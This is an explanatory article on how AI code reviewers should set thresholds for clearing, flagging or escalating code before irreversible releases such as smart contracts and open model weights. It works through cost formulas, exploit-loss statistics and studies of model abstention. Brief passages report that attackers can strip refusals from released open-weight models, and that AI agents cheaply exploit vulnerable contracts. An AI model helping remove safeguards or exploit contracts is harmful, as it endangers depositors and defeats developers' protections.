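# How AI Reviewers Should Set Confidence Thresholds When Deployment Is Irreversible

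## What an automated reviewer decides before an irreversible deployment

An automated reviewer is an AI system that examines code, firmware or a trained model before release and reports any flaws it finds. Companies already use such systems on everyday software, where developers can usually fix a missed bug with an update. But a program on a blockchain, the start-up code inside a chip and the published parameters of an AI model can't be repaired this way, and they can stay in use, flaws included, for as long as anyone runs them. The reviewer has to be right before the release, so it matters a great deal how confident it must be before it reports a flaw or clears the code.

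In a hypothetical case, a small team plans to put a savings contract on the Ethereum blockchain tomorrow. The contract is a few hundred lines of code that will accept deposits from strangers and repay them according to set rules. The reviewer has read all of it and suspects one flaw, a rounding step in the withdrawal function that may pay out slightly too much. It estimates a 15% chance that the flaw is real. If it reports the flaw, the team may lose a week checking something harmless. If it clears the code and the flaw is real, the deposits are at risk from the first hour. It can also abstain, declining to give a verdict because it is too uncertain. Abstention usually leads to escalation, a further check, in most cases by a human expert.

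### What makes a release hard to take back

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The Ethereum developer guide *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack without a shop assistant. The contract's code and data sit at a fixed address, where users and other contracts can call it. By default nobody can delete the contract, and nobody can reverse a transaction made through it.

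Boot code is the first program a device runs when switched on. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that on these devices it sits in read-only memory called the Boot ROM. The manufacturer writes this code into the chip during manufacture, and the device runs it without checking it first. The code uses an Apple public key stored in the Boot ROM to verify the signature on the next program, the bootloader, which then verifies the core of the operating system. Every later check therefore depends on code that Apple cannot change once the chip is made, so a corrected version can go only into new chips.

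An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to input. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. A flaw in the released model may be a dangerous capability, or a safeguard that a little extra training removes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers two of the company's open models, warns that determined attackers could remove the models' refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, delisting a model from hosting sites deters many casual users, but anyone who has stored or rehosted a copy still has it.

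*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. It concludes that developers should set the capability levels that trigger extra evaluation more conservatively for open models than for closed ones.

How irreversible a deployment is depends largely on choices developers make before release. A second Ethereum guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, explains that nobody can change the program at a given address, but a developer can change which program runs when users call that address. A common method is the proxy, a permanent contract that stores users' data and the address of another contract containing the logic. To upgrade, the developer publishes a new logic contract and points the proxy to it. A team without a proxy can still publish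 a corrected contract, copy the balances across and persuade users to move, but this takes time and incurs fees. Some teams add a timelock, a mandatory delay before an upgrade takes effect. The delay gives users time to leave if they distrust the change, but it also slows urgent patches.

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that 3% of the 44 million contracts in its dataset were upgradeable proxies. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 57,118 open-source proxy contracts and found that only 583, about 1%, had ever been upgraded on Ethereum, though that may only mean that few needed it. In 36 of the upgrades, the new version conflicted with the way the old one had laid out its stored data.

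Phones and AI models also have intermediate cases. An iPhone's bootloader and operating system are signed software that Apple can replace, and if either fails to load, the owner can restore the phone by connecting it to a computer. An AI developer can keep a model fully private, make it downloadable, or choose an option in between, such as a chat application, access through a programming interface, or access for fine-tuning. With these intermediate options, the developer still holds the weights and can fix the model for everyone at once. The developer can also release the model to progressively larger groups and look for faults before making the weights public.

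Fixing the code does not by itself repair the harm. A proxy upgrade changes a smart contract's code for every user, but transactions already made through the old code stand. New model weights reach only the downstream developers who adopt them, as Tse and colleagues point out, and the old file keeps working for everyone else.

### How an AI review runs

A typical review begins with a search for candidate flaws. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 83 "skills" for this job, which are folders of instructions that an AI agent can load when needed. They ran seven combinations of agent and model on real audit tasks and found a common sequence of steps. The agent reads its instructions, explores the folders, reads the project's description files, analyses the code, traces and tests what looks suspicious, and writes a report.

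Later steps assess only the candidate flaws that the search finds, so they can't recover any it misses. The skills vary widely in what they search for. Gao and colleagues sorted the flaws that the skills name into 37 categories, and the median skill covers nine of them. Many skills cover classic errors such as faulty access control, but coverage of flaws specific to one financial protocol is patchy.

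Some reviewers then verify their findings before reporting them. Anthropic's *Code Review*, which reads pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. It then checks the candidates against how the code actually behaves to filter out false alarms. Some contract auditors divide the work similarly. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes GPTLens, in which one agent proposes weaknesses and another, the critic, suppresses those that look false. Of the 83 skills, 46 require explicit validation, either evidence for the finding or a demonstration that someone could exploit it, and the other 37 let the agent report directly.

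The reviewer then judges confidence and severity separately for each remaining candidate. Confidence is its estimate of how likely the flaw is to be real, and severity is how much damage the flaw would do if it were. A reviewer can be nearly certain of a trivial flaw but doubtful about a ruinous one, like the rounding step in the savings contract. Anthropic's *Code Review* removes duplicate findings, ranks the rest by severity, and posts them on the lines of code they concern. It separates "Important" bugs, which the team should fix before merging, from "Nits", which are worth fixing but should not hold up the change. A smaller plugin with the same name scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence and by default posts only those at 80 or above.

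### The four outcomes and how to count them

A reviewer that gives a verdict has either reported a real flaw, missed one (a false negative), raised a false alarm (a false positive), or correctly found no flaw. Abstentions are counted in a separate column. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate these outcomes for a reviewer that examines 1,000 contracts, each with at most one serious flaw.

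| | Reports a flaw | Finds none | Abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| No real flaw | 30 | 700 | 170 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 710 | 200 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 40%. It includes the 30 flawed contracts on which the reviewer abstained, whose flaws a human expert may still catch. The 10 flawed contracts on which it found nothing are more dangerous because they may not be checked again. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 60 of 90, or 67%.

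Precision and recall can differ widely in practice. In the best configuration that Gao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model and access to the skills found 97 of 120 known flaws, a recall of 81%. Only those 97 of its 293 reports, or a third, matched a known flaw. The others were probably false alarms, though some could be real flaws missing from the list. Precision alone can therefore mislead. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This figure doesn't measure missed flaws, because engineers can mark only the findings the tool makes.

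Two further measures describe a reviewer that may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases: 10 missed flaws and 30 false alarms in 800 verdicts make 5%. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, state the definitions formally. A classifier f produces a verdict on a case x, and a selector g lets it through if a confidence score s(x) exceeds a threshold γ:

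g(x) = 1 if s(x) > γ, and 0 (abstain) otherwise

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / coverage

E is the average over all cases, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Raising γ lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score tends to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

This loss counts both kinds of error equally, which is a serious limitation when a release is final. If the table had 30 flawed contracts in the "finds none" column and only 10 false alarms, with the same number of abstentions, selective risk would still be 5%, but three times as many flawed contracts would go live with no warning. The share of contracts in the "finds none" column that are flawed is more useful to someone about to deposit money. In the actual table, that share is 10 of 710, or 1.4%.

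Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual frequency. If a reviewer marks 50 findings as 80% likely to be real, about 40 of them should be real. Calibration alone does not make a reviewer useful. One that gave every contract in the table a 10% chance of a flaw would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any contract from another. A reviewer can also sort cases very well while its percentages are wrong. Heng and Soh show that the best possible score for deciding when to abstain ranks cases by the likelihood of seeing such a case among the classifier's correct verdicts, divided by the likelihood of seeing it among the wrong ones. Any other score that puts the cases in the same order does equally well. Accurate percentages matter, however, when someone wants to compare a 15% chance of a flaw with the money at stake.

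### Mentioning, blocking and clearing

A threshold is the probability or score at which the reviewer switches from one action to another. Reviewers take at least three different actions, and each needs its own threshold. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, a reviewer can comment on a pull request, request changes or approve it. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, only leaves comments.

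The threshold for mentioning a finding can be low, since a developer needs only a few minutes to read it. But too many mentions bury the important ones, which is why there are defaults such as the plugin's 80. Blocking a release is more disruptive, so a team will usually want both higher confidence and real severity before it lets an automated reviewer do so. Anthropic's tool never blocks a release. Its status check always ends as "neutral", and a team that wants a gate has to build one from the count of Important findings. Anthropic notes that the check also ends as neutral when a review fails or runs out of time, so a gate that passes any change with no reported problems would let an unreviewed change through.

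A reviewer decides whether to mention or block one finding at a time, but clearing code is a claim about all of it, including any flaws the search missed. Gao and colleagues quote Manuel Aráoz, co-founder of the security company OpenZeppelin, as saying that "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit." Small doubts about individual findings therefore add up. Suppose a reviewer drops 20 candidate flaws because each has only a 5% chance of being real. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though each decision to drop a candidate looks sensible on its own.

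Tool makers have been slow to let AI approve code changes. Anthropic leaves approval to people, and GitHub began to allow AI approval in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the restrictions. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but the assessment counts as an approval only if administrators enable this. They can also limit these approvals to certain files, and an approval lapses if a developer adds new code. These rules apply to pull requests, which a team can usually revert after merging. By contrast, a clean report on a smart contract, meaning a review that ends with no unresolved serious flaw, may be the last check before the code becomes permanent.

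Suppose the team with the savings contract has told its reviewer to mention any flaw that is more than 10% likely, to block the release if a serious flaw is more than 50% likely, and to clear the code only if the chance of any serious flaw is below 1%. The reviewer estimates a 15% chance that the rounding step has a serious flaw. It mentions the flaw, but it can neither block the release nor clear the code, so it abstains and passes the case to a human expert. A tool with a single threshold of 50% would have reported nothing, and the team might well have read that as approval.

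## Estimating the cost of a missed flaw and of a false alarm

The thresholds of 10%, 50% and 1% in the savings-contract example were arbitrary. Sensible ones depend on what each kind of error costs. For a contract that holds money, a rough price for a missed flaw is the product of three quantities:

expected cost of a miss = value exposed × chance that someone exploits the flaw × share of the loss that nobody recovers

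The value exposed is the money an attacker could reach through the flaw, and it changes over time. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran AI agents against simulated copies of live contracts and found one flaw worth about $2,500 on the day of the test. A few months earlier, at the contract's peak, it would have yielded nearly $19,000. Since an attacker can wait, a team should base the cost of a miss on the most the contract is likely to hold, which may be far more than its balance at launch. The formula leaves out legal costs and lost reputation, so it gives a low estimate.

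### What attackers have taken

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 findings from 22 security firms' public audit reports with 218 attacks that the news site rekt.news documented between January 2022 and late March 2026. The attacks cost about US$7.76 billion in total. Beyer excluded "rug pulls", in which a project's founders run off with the money, and entries without a credible figure for the theft, then assigned each remaining incident one main cause. The table lists the eight costliest.

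| Root cause | Incidents | Total loss (US$ million) | Mean loss (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 | 42.1 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 12 | 1,511 | 125.9 |
| Faulty access control | 30 | 994 | 33.1 |
| Manipulated price data | 43 | 666 | 15.5 |
| Attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains | 4 | 593 | 148.3 |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 516 | 258.0 |
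| Errors in business logic | 37 | 298 | 8.1 |
| Arithmetic errors | 7 | 288 | 41.1 |

Stolen private keys and phishing were the two most costly kinds of attack, and no code reviewer, human or automated, could have prevented them. A thief who has a private key, the secret that authorises transactions, does not need a flaw in the contract. Beyer attributes 49.6% of all losses to these two causes together with attacks on outside software suppliers and on a project's voting system. The remaining 149 incidents had an average loss of about $26 million. The pattern is similar in more recent figures. In *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, Rivas (2026) reports that the security company CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses that month, $207.6 million of it from breached wallets.

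Beyer also found that 105 of the 218 incidents, or 48%, hit protocols that had undergone at least one public audit. (A protocol here is a set of contracts that together provide a service such as lending.) Those 105 incidents account for about $4.3 billion. The 48% doesn't measure the share of serious flaws that auditors miss.

A miss rate counts only flaws in the reviewed code, and many of the 105 incidents involved none. In the largest, the theft of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, staff approved a disguised change to a wallet contract after a phishing attack. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface that staff used to approve the change. Beyer places nine of the twelve largest incidents outside the scope of a code audit, although the paper's list seems to support only eight. The other four include an $80 million theft from Fei and Rari through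 reentrancy, a coding error that lets an attacker call a function again before its first run has finished. Even when the code was at fault, auditors had not always seen the faulty part, because some teams changed the code after the audit or left some of it out of the audit.

The 48% also isn't a miss rate, because it leaves out the flaws that auditors found and developers fixed, as well as the missed flaws that nobody has exploited yet. It also can't show whether audits make theft less likely unless we know what share of all protocols had been audited. If 80% had, a 48% share of incidents would suggest that audited protocols were safer. If only 20% had, it would suggest that they were less safe, though attackers may just prefer the richer protocols that can afford audits.

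### What heavy-tailed losses do to an average

The 218 incidents cost an average of $35.6 million each, but this average overstates the cost of a typical missed flaw. The eight largest incidents make up 50.6% of the total and the twenty largest 71.4%, while the remaining 198 average about $11 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to dominate the total.

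The averages for individual causes are even less reliable. The mean loss is about 19 times the median for phishing and 42 times the median for attacks on bridges. Arithmetic errors, the closest category to the savings contract's rounding step, have a mean loss of $41.1 million, but most of the total comes from one $223 million theft from the exchange Cetus. The other six losses average about $11 million.

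A single new incident can also change the average substantially. According to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026), thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026, apparently through an engineer's laptop. Adding that theft to Beyer's data would raise the average from $35.6 million to about $64 million but barely change the median.

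The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, shows roughly how slowly such averages settle. The chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the largest fraction q of incidents accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all losses. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Beyer does not fit this distribution, but as a rough illustration, the shares of the eight and the twenty largest incidents imply values of α of about 1.26 and 1.16. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the average converges more slowly than usual. At an α of 1.2, halving the typical error in the average takes about 64 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for ordinary data.

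A team estimating the cost of a missed flaw in its own contract can mostly avoid this problem. An attacker can't take more than the contract holds or can draw on, so the team can use the contract's expected balance instead of an industry average. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an exploit yielded depended mainly on the assets in the contract, and that none of their measures of complexity correlated meaningfully with it. The estimate for a large contract should therefore be very different from the estimate for a small one, even if both have simple bugs.

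Rare, very large losses matter more to a company that reviews thousands of contracts. In the part of Xiao and colleagues' benchmark that covers the most recent attacks, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value that AI agents extracted. A reviewer that found every other flaw but missed those two would have high recall, yet prevent only 8% of the loss.

### How likely an attacker is to exploit a missed flaw

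Older evidence suggests that attackers leave most flawed contracts alone. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2021), Perez and Livshits followed 23,327 contracts flagged by at least one of six academic tools and found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. According to *DAppSCAN* (2023), which summarises the study, the exploits involved 8,487 ether (Ethereum's currency), or 0.27% of the roughly 3 million ether in the flagged contracts.

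This 2% is too low to use as the chance that someone exploits a real flaw, because the flagged contracts included false alarms and flaws that could do no harm. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) gives a sense of how common harmless flaws are. It tried to write a working attack on each of 143 contracts from a standard collection of vulnerable code, and succeeded with 91 (63.6%). In 30 of the other 52, only the contract's owner could trigger the flaw, or triggering it had no bad effect. In nine more, no public function gave outsiders a way to reach the flaw.

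Even a usable flaw causes no loss until somebody finds it, and AI has made finding flaws much cheaper. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Each agent found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulated theft. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a small average profit of $109 per flaw. The researchers expected costs to keep falling. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to build a successful attack had fallen by 70%.

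Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. An anonymous well-wisher found the other and moved the money to safety. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but neither flaw stayed hidden for long, even though the sums were tiny.

Xiao and colleagues also tested models on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The agents exploited 55.8% of them, up from 2% a year earlier. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 541 real attacks, reports that its best agent exploited 43.7% of the cases it was given. Codex with GPT-5.5 made the most simulated profit, $57.4 million from 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The best score for repairing the flaws was only 23.4%.

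These percentages make the old 2% look badly out of date. At a dollar or two per scan, an attacker can afford to check contracts that were never worth a human expert's time, including small ones that once escaped notice. But the percentages don't measure the chance that an attacker will exploit a given missed flaw, because both benchmarks consist of contracts that somebody had already robbed.

The chance that attackers exploit a flaw also grows with time. Suppose they have a 2% chance of finding and exploiting it each month. If the months are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A team that can patch its code may find and fix the flaw first, but a team whose contract can't be changed has to estimate the risk over the whole time the contract holds money.

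### How much money comes back, and what bounties suggest

Recovery depends mainly on whether somebody has the power to freeze the stolen assets and uses it in time. Binance said within about a day that it had frozen around $3 billion of the $6.3 billion. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) also describes a 2022 attack on Binance, in which a hacker created about $570 million in new tokens but got away with only about $115 million after the company stepped in. Beyer's list records what appears to be the same attack as a loss of $586 million. Published totals can therefore overstate what victims finally lost.

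In other cases there is little to freeze. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a thief who quickly converted the stolen tokens to ether and passed it through Tornado Cash, which hides where money came from, so that the companies issuing the tokens could no longer freeze them. A small team whose contract has no pause function and no operator should probably assume it will recover nothing.

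Some victims offer the thief a share of the money for returning the rest. Chainflip offered 10% of the haul, about $1.2 million. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* reports that Hydration, another blockchain project, also offered 10% after losing that amount. If thieves accepted half of such offers, and teams recovered nothing otherwise, the expected recovery would be 45% of the loss. That acceptance rate is invented, and a team would be unwise to count on it.

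Bug bounties, which developers pay for reports of flaws that no one has yet exploited, give a second indication of what a miss costs. A team has little reason to pay more for a report than it expects the flaw to cost, so a reward it offers willingly sets a rough minimum for that cost. curl, an open-source project for transferring data over the internet, paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between 2019 and January 2026, or about $1,150 each. The 10% offers are about 200 to 1,000 times larger. They are not ordinary bounties, since the money was already gone, but much of the gap makes sense because curl holds no deposits and can ship a fix in its next release.

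Bounties are still a crude measure. They depend on what a project can afford, and many people will report a flaw for far less than the harm it could do. curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, so a severe flaw in it could easily do more than $1,150 of damage.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm mainly wastes the time of the people who have to check it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has documented this waste in unusual detail. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports to curl's bounty programme described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived, the share fell below 5%.

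The checking time needed to find one real vulnerability is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are real. If checking a report takes, say, three hours, finding one takes about 20 hours when 15% of reports are real and 60 hours when 5% are. The threefold difference is the same whatever the time per report.

curl tried several remedies before it gave up on paying for reports. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

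The junk reports then largely stopped, but the heavy workload continued. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl developer Stenberg describes receiving more reports, of much better quality, from March onwards. Nearly all showed signs of AI help, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities returned to its earlier level of about 15 to 16%. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted anything in the hope of payment, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and one project's history isn't enough to separate the two effects. By late May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and checking them took up almost all of Stenberg's working time.

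Many of these reports describe genuine bugs that pose no security risk, so not every unconfirmed report is a waste. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reviews 45 findings from an AI scanner. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Fixing the 36 bugs helps a project that can release updates, and might help a team about to make its code permanent even more. The loss is the extra urgency and paperwork that a security label brings.

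A less obvious harm of a false alarm is that acting on it can introduce a real flaw. The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the finding described. The curl developers knew their code well enough to reject it. A hurried team that accepted such a fix the day before a permanent release would have shipped the vulnerability for good.

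Too many alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. *DAppSCAN* describes an earlier study in which nine automated tools together flagged 97% of 47,518 contracts as vulnerable. Such a warning carries almost no information because, by Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw given a warning can't exceed the original chance divided by 0.97. If 10% of contracts have a serious flaw, the warning raises the estimate to 10.3% at most. Developers can reasonably ignore such warnings, but they will then also ignore the correct ones. The cost of a false alarm therefore includes real flaws that people overlook later, and it depends partly on how much attention reviewers have to spare.

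Overload can even make missed flaws more harmful. Since late October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that more volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. curl can limit the damage by keeping severe flaws private and releasing updates, but the owners of a permanent contract don't have that option.

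For a team about to launch, delay may cost more than checking. Suppose the savings contract will hold at most $2 million, and the team expects to recover 10% of any theft. A false alarm would occupy two engineers for a week, at a cost of $8,000, and postpone $2,000 in fees, for a total of $10,000. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the comparison changes with the chance of exploitation.

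| Chance that someone exploits the flaw | Expected cost of a miss | Compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $36,000 | 3.6 times |
| 50% | $900,000 | 90 times |
| 90% | $1,620,000 | 162 times |

The cost of a false alarm is fairly easy to estimate, and the team can limit it by deciding when to stop checking. The cost of a miss varies 45-fold depending on a probability that nobody has measured well. If the team is unsure which row applies, it should average the rows' costs, weighting each by its plausibility. If the team gives the 50% row only a one-in-four chance of being right and the 2% row the other three-in-four, the expected cost of a miss is $252,000, about 25 times that of a false alarm.

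## Setting thresholds for clearing, flagging and escalating

Once a team has put a price on each kind of error, it can calculate its thresholds instead of guessing them. It works out the expected cost of each action the reviewer could take and chooses the cheapest. For a contract much larger than the savings contract, for example, the team might put the cost of a missed flaw, M, at $8 million, based on the value exposed, the chance of exploitation and the likely recovery. A false alarm might cost A = $4,000, about a week of one engineer's time, and an expert opinion E = $1,000. These figures are invented.

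### Flagging or clearing

Suppose first that no expert is available. The reviewer can flag the contract, which holds up the release until the team has dealt with the suspected flaw, or clear it. Let p be the probability that the contract contains a serious flaw. Clearing costs M if there is a flaw, so its expected cost is pM. Flagging costs A if there is none, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when

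pM > (1 − p)A, or equivalently p > A / (A + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold for any choice between two actions. In this example, the threshold is 4,000 / 8,004,000, or about 0.05%. So the reviewer should hold up the release for a one-in-2,000 chance of a serious flaw, even though a release with that level of risk will nearly always turn out not to have one. Similarly, Elkan notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

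Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If both were ten times larger, the threshold would stay the same.

The simple formula assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing, but the team also spends time on flaws that turn out to be real. Elkan's general formula includes these costs, and Elkan warns that people often measure them inconsistently. For example, a widely used dataset of German loan applications assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If the team spends $4,000 on every flagged contract, whether or not the flaw is real, the threshold becomes A/M. This raises the threshold only from 0.04998% to 0.05%, because a miss costs so much more than a check.

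Some products report only findings that score at least 80%. If the reviewer can only flag or clear, and the score is a true probability, that threshold minimises expected cost only when A / (A + M) = 0.8, which means a false alarm (A) costs four times as much as a miss (M). If a false alarm costs $4,000, a miss would have to cost $1,000. In the case where a miss costs $8 million, a reviewer with an 80% threshold would clear a contract that had a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The expected cost of clearing it would be $800,000, compared with $3,600 for flagging it.

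### Adding an expert

In 1970 C. K. Chow added abstention as a third option with a fixed loss. Chow counted all errors equally, but later work extended the rule to any set of losses. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the general rule, which is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected loss, or abstain if even that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

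Assume for now that the expert is always right, so escalation costs exactly E. Clearing is then the best choice when pM < E, and flagging is the best choice when (1 − p)A < E. This gives two thresholds:

- clear when p < E/M = 0.0125%
- flag when p > 1 − E/A = 75%

Between them, the reviewer escalates. The table shows the expected cost of each action at three probabilities.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Clear | Flag | Escalate | Cheapest |
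|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $800 | $4,000 | $1,000 | Clear |
| 1% | $80,000 | $3,960 | $1,000 | Escalate |
| 90% | $7,200,000 | $400 | $1,000 | Flag |

The expert takes over almost all the cases that the two-action rule would have flagged, and some that it would have cleared. Escalation is worthwhile only if E is less than AM / (A + M), which is $3,998 here. If the expert charged more, the reviewer would do better with the single threshold of 0.05%.

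An 80% threshold looks more reasonable here. It is the right point at which to flag without asking an expert if a false alarm is five times as bad as having to ask one. But the reviewer then has to escalate the cases below 80% rather than drop them.

### Cheaper misses and fallible experts

The clearing threshold is inversely proportional to M, the cost of a miss. It is 0.125% if a miss costs $800,000 and 12.5% if a miss costs $8,000. The flagging threshold stays at 75%, because the choice between flagging and asking a perfect expert doesn't depend on M. The two thresholds meet when M is about $1,333, and below that the expert is no longer worth the fee.

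For the savings contract, a false alarm cost $10,000, and the estimated cost of a miss ranged from $36,000 to $1.62 million, depending on how likely attackers were to exploit it. With the same $1,000 expert, the clearing threshold is between 0.06% and 2.8%, and the flagging threshold is 90%. The suspicious rounding step, at 15%, falls between the two thresholds across that whole range, so a team can send it to the expert even if it is very unsure of the cost of a miss.

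Experts miss some flaws, which greatly lowers the upper threshold. Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost of abstention, so the cost of these misses has to be added separately. If the expert misses a share m of real flaws and raises no false alarms, escalation costs E + pmM. The reviewer should clear below E / ((1 − m)M) and flag above (A − E) / (A + mM).

| Expert's miss rate | Clear below | Flag above |
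|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0125% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.0125% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.0126% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.0139% | 0.37% |
| 50% | 0.025% | 0.075% |

If a case has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, treating the flaw as real and fixing it is cheaper than escalating to an expert, even one who catches 99% of flaws. The 1% of flaws the expert misses adds $40,000 to the expected cost of escalation, while flagging costs only $2,000.

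This result assumes that the team fixes every real flaw the reviewer flags, which favours flagging. But developers can also dismiss a correct warning. If they do so for a share d of real flaws, the upper threshold becomes (A − E) / (A + (m − d)M). If developers dismiss real flaws as often as the expert misses them, the threshold returns to 75%. The threshold therefore depends on how reliable the expert is compared with whoever would otherwise handle the warning.

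### Telling the model what an error costs

So far the reviewer has supplied a probability, and something outside it has applied the threshold. A team could instead tell the model the cost of an error and let it choose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed doing this in benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. The proposed instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

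q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the penalty also makes comparisons between models fairer. When the penalty is unstated, cautious models win under some scoring rules and bold models under others, but a model that adapts to a stated penalty could be best under all of them.

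A contract reviewer would need a separate penalty for each verdict. Compared with escalation, a correct flag saves the $1,000 fee and a false alarm wastes an extra $3,000, so the penalty for a wrong flag is 3. A correct clearance also saves $1,000, but a wrong one loses $7,999,000, so the penalty for a wrong clearance is 7,999. To clear a contract, the reviewer would have to be more than 99.9875% sure that it was sound.

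In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested much smaller penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 if it always abstains.

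Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similarly flat response, even when they told models to use their own confidence in deciding whether to answer. They then made that decision for the models by comparing each stated confidence with the correct threshold. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models they list improved, but none reached zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

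*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always abstained. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

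More abstention doesn't necessarily mean that a model is following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. They may have failed to compare the probability with the threshold, but the test can't rule out other causes. For instance, half of the models also gave weight to their own confidence in the answer.

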